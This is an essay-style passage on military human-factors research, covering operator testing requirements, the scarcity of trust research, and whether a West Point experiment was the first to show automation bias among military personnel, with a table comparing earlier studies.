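Armed forces usually test equipment against written requirements. In Vincenzi's volume, Jennifer Narkevicius and Peggy Heffner, of two US naval aviation organisations, complain that these requirements traditionally covered hardware and software but not the people who operate and maintain a weapon. A programme must meet set criteria to move from one phase to the next. If the requirements don't state what operators must be able to do, the programme can meet those criteria without anyone measuring whether they can do it.

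Two invented requirements for an air-defence system show the difference:

- The software must label 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly. Engineers can test this overnight on recorded radar tracks without an operator.
- Crews must reject at least 90 per cent of false missile labels within a minute. Only crews can show whether they can do this.

The second requirement is more expensive to test. If crews rejected 29 false labels in a row, testers could be 95 per cent confident that they meet the standard, because crews who reject 90 per cent of false labels have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). If crews failed once, the test would need 46 false labels. With one false label in each hour-long scenario, so that crews did not learn to expect them, the test would take 29 hours of crew time with no failures, or 46 with one. This is a small expense for a missile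 system, so cost alone is a poor reason not to run the test.

Narkevicius and Heffner write from experience and give no figures for how many programmes left operators out. Konaev and colleagues give a rough idea of more recent priorities. They found that 2 per cent of research components on autonomy and 4 per cent of those on AI mentioned trust, though they counted only public budget documents, which leave out classified programmes. They explain the low figures by saying that trust is abstract and hard to measure, so defence research favours qualities such as security and robustness, which engineers can build into a machine.

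Some programmes do give operators a central part. Konaev and colleagues describe one at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which fighter instructors were to monitor AI systems as they learned to dogfight. The scenarios were to become harder once the pilots found the systems trustworthy. The developers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. These cases do not refute the complaint about requirements, but they show that programme managers can choose differently.

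Lack of money, a related explanation, doesn't fit the Canadian case. Bryant's project underspent its budget because its field test did not take place, so getting into an exercise was a bigger problem than funding.

### Careers in general theory

University researchers may also have little to gain from studying a particular group of operators. A finding about "people and automation" interests more journals and readers than one about Patriot crews, and researchers can study students to get the general finding. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect.

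Serving operators were seldom studied partly because of how researchers write their papers. Hughes and Habli read 252 papers on human-AI teams and discarded 111 because those papers used the term only for the combined performance of people and AI and gave no further information about the set-up. A field that lets authors leave out who does what in a team is unlikely to insist that they test people who do the real job. Kohn and colleagues find that new ways of measuring trust appear every year, and that the papers introducing them often discuss older measures only to point out their faults. A new measure is general enough for other researchers to cite, unlike a trial of an old one on missile crews.

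Papers from the 2004 conference suggest that universities, rather than the armed forces, did most of the research on trust. Four of the five papers with trust in their titles came entirely from universities, and the fifth came from a university and a Portuguese air traffic control organisation. Five of the nine papers in the military section came from the US armed forces or their laboratories, and none of the nine has trust in its title. One conference is too small a sample to show whether this pattern held across the field.

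A good defence of general theory is that much of it holds for experts too. Many of the experienced pilots in the 1994 study of route planning behaved much as a theory based on novices would predict. Some psychologists, including Jessie Chen, have made careers in military laboratories, but Chen still tested stand-ins for serving operators there. That suggests career incentives in universities are only part of the reason serving operators were seldom studied.

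### Was West Point first?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that their West Point experiment provides "the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". Earlier researchers had run experiments on military people and automation, and whether any of them had already provided such evidence depends on what they measured. An experiment can detect automation bias only if the machine is sometimes wrong and participants can act on its advice, so measuring trust or reliance is not enough.

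| Study | Military participants | What it measured | Could it show automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daly (2002) | 40 student officers and officer trainees | Trust and share of advice accepted | No. The software never began to fail |
| Kox and colleagues (2022) | 65 Dutch personnel | Trust before and after wrong advice | No. They could not act on the advice |
| Wilson and colleagues (2022) | 22 drone operators | Trust | Possibly, but the report omits how often they used the aid's suggestions |
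| Ranes and colleagues (2025) | 17 Army aviators | Trust, use of automation and task scores | Not directly. It measured how much they used the automation, not which errors they copied |
| Kahn and colleagues (2026) | 236 cadets | Changes from a right answer to a wrong one | Yes, but only errors of commission |

The claim holds in a narrow form, since none of the four earlier studies published a count of how often military participants followed wrong advice. But it covers only cadets and one of the two forms of automation bias. An unpublished or restricted report could also have come first without outsiders knowing.

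Automation bias in a military task had also been studied before. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* reports an experiment in which people used an automated target recognition system to look for mines. When the system gave more false alarms, participants became more willing to report a mine, although mines were no more common. This shift nearly disappeared among participants who had been told the false-alarm rate. The researchers suggested automation bias as an explanation.

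Kahn and colleagues write that behavioural research on automation bias in military contexts is limited. Where they looked may partly explain this claim. Their references include early psychological experiments on automation bias, reviews from medicine and Lushenko's surveys of military attitudes. They do not cite Daly and Biros on task load, Cummings on strike planning, Dzindolet and colleagues on camouflaged soldiers or Hawley on Patriot. They also do not cite Kox and colleagues, who had already compared civilians with military personnel in the same experiment.

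The researchers may have read the work without citing it. They were writing for scholars of international relations, and may have thought that studies of trust and reliance were irrelevant. Still, it looks as though they overlooked research from another field. Their mistake about Aegis and the Iranian airliner, which the official inquiry would have corrected, also suggests this.

Researchers can easily miss relevant studies because different fields use different terms. Political scientists search for "automation bias" and "decision support", while Army psychologists may have described the same problem as "reliance", "misuse" or "human-agent teaming". Kohn and colleagues warn that scientists may duplicate each other's work even within trust research.

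This separation weakened the West Point study, which did not use signal detection theory as the Toronto team had earlier. The method could have helped to show whether cadets resisted wrong advice because they distrusted the AI or because they were better at recognising aircraft. It would also have required a clear count of right and wrong advice, which the paper's figures for algorithm aversion lack.

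Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, officers from other services and people in mid or late career. Wilson and colleagues had tested sergeants and staff sergeants four years earlier, so their unpublished records of how often the operators clicked on the aid's suggestions may already contain some of the evidence.
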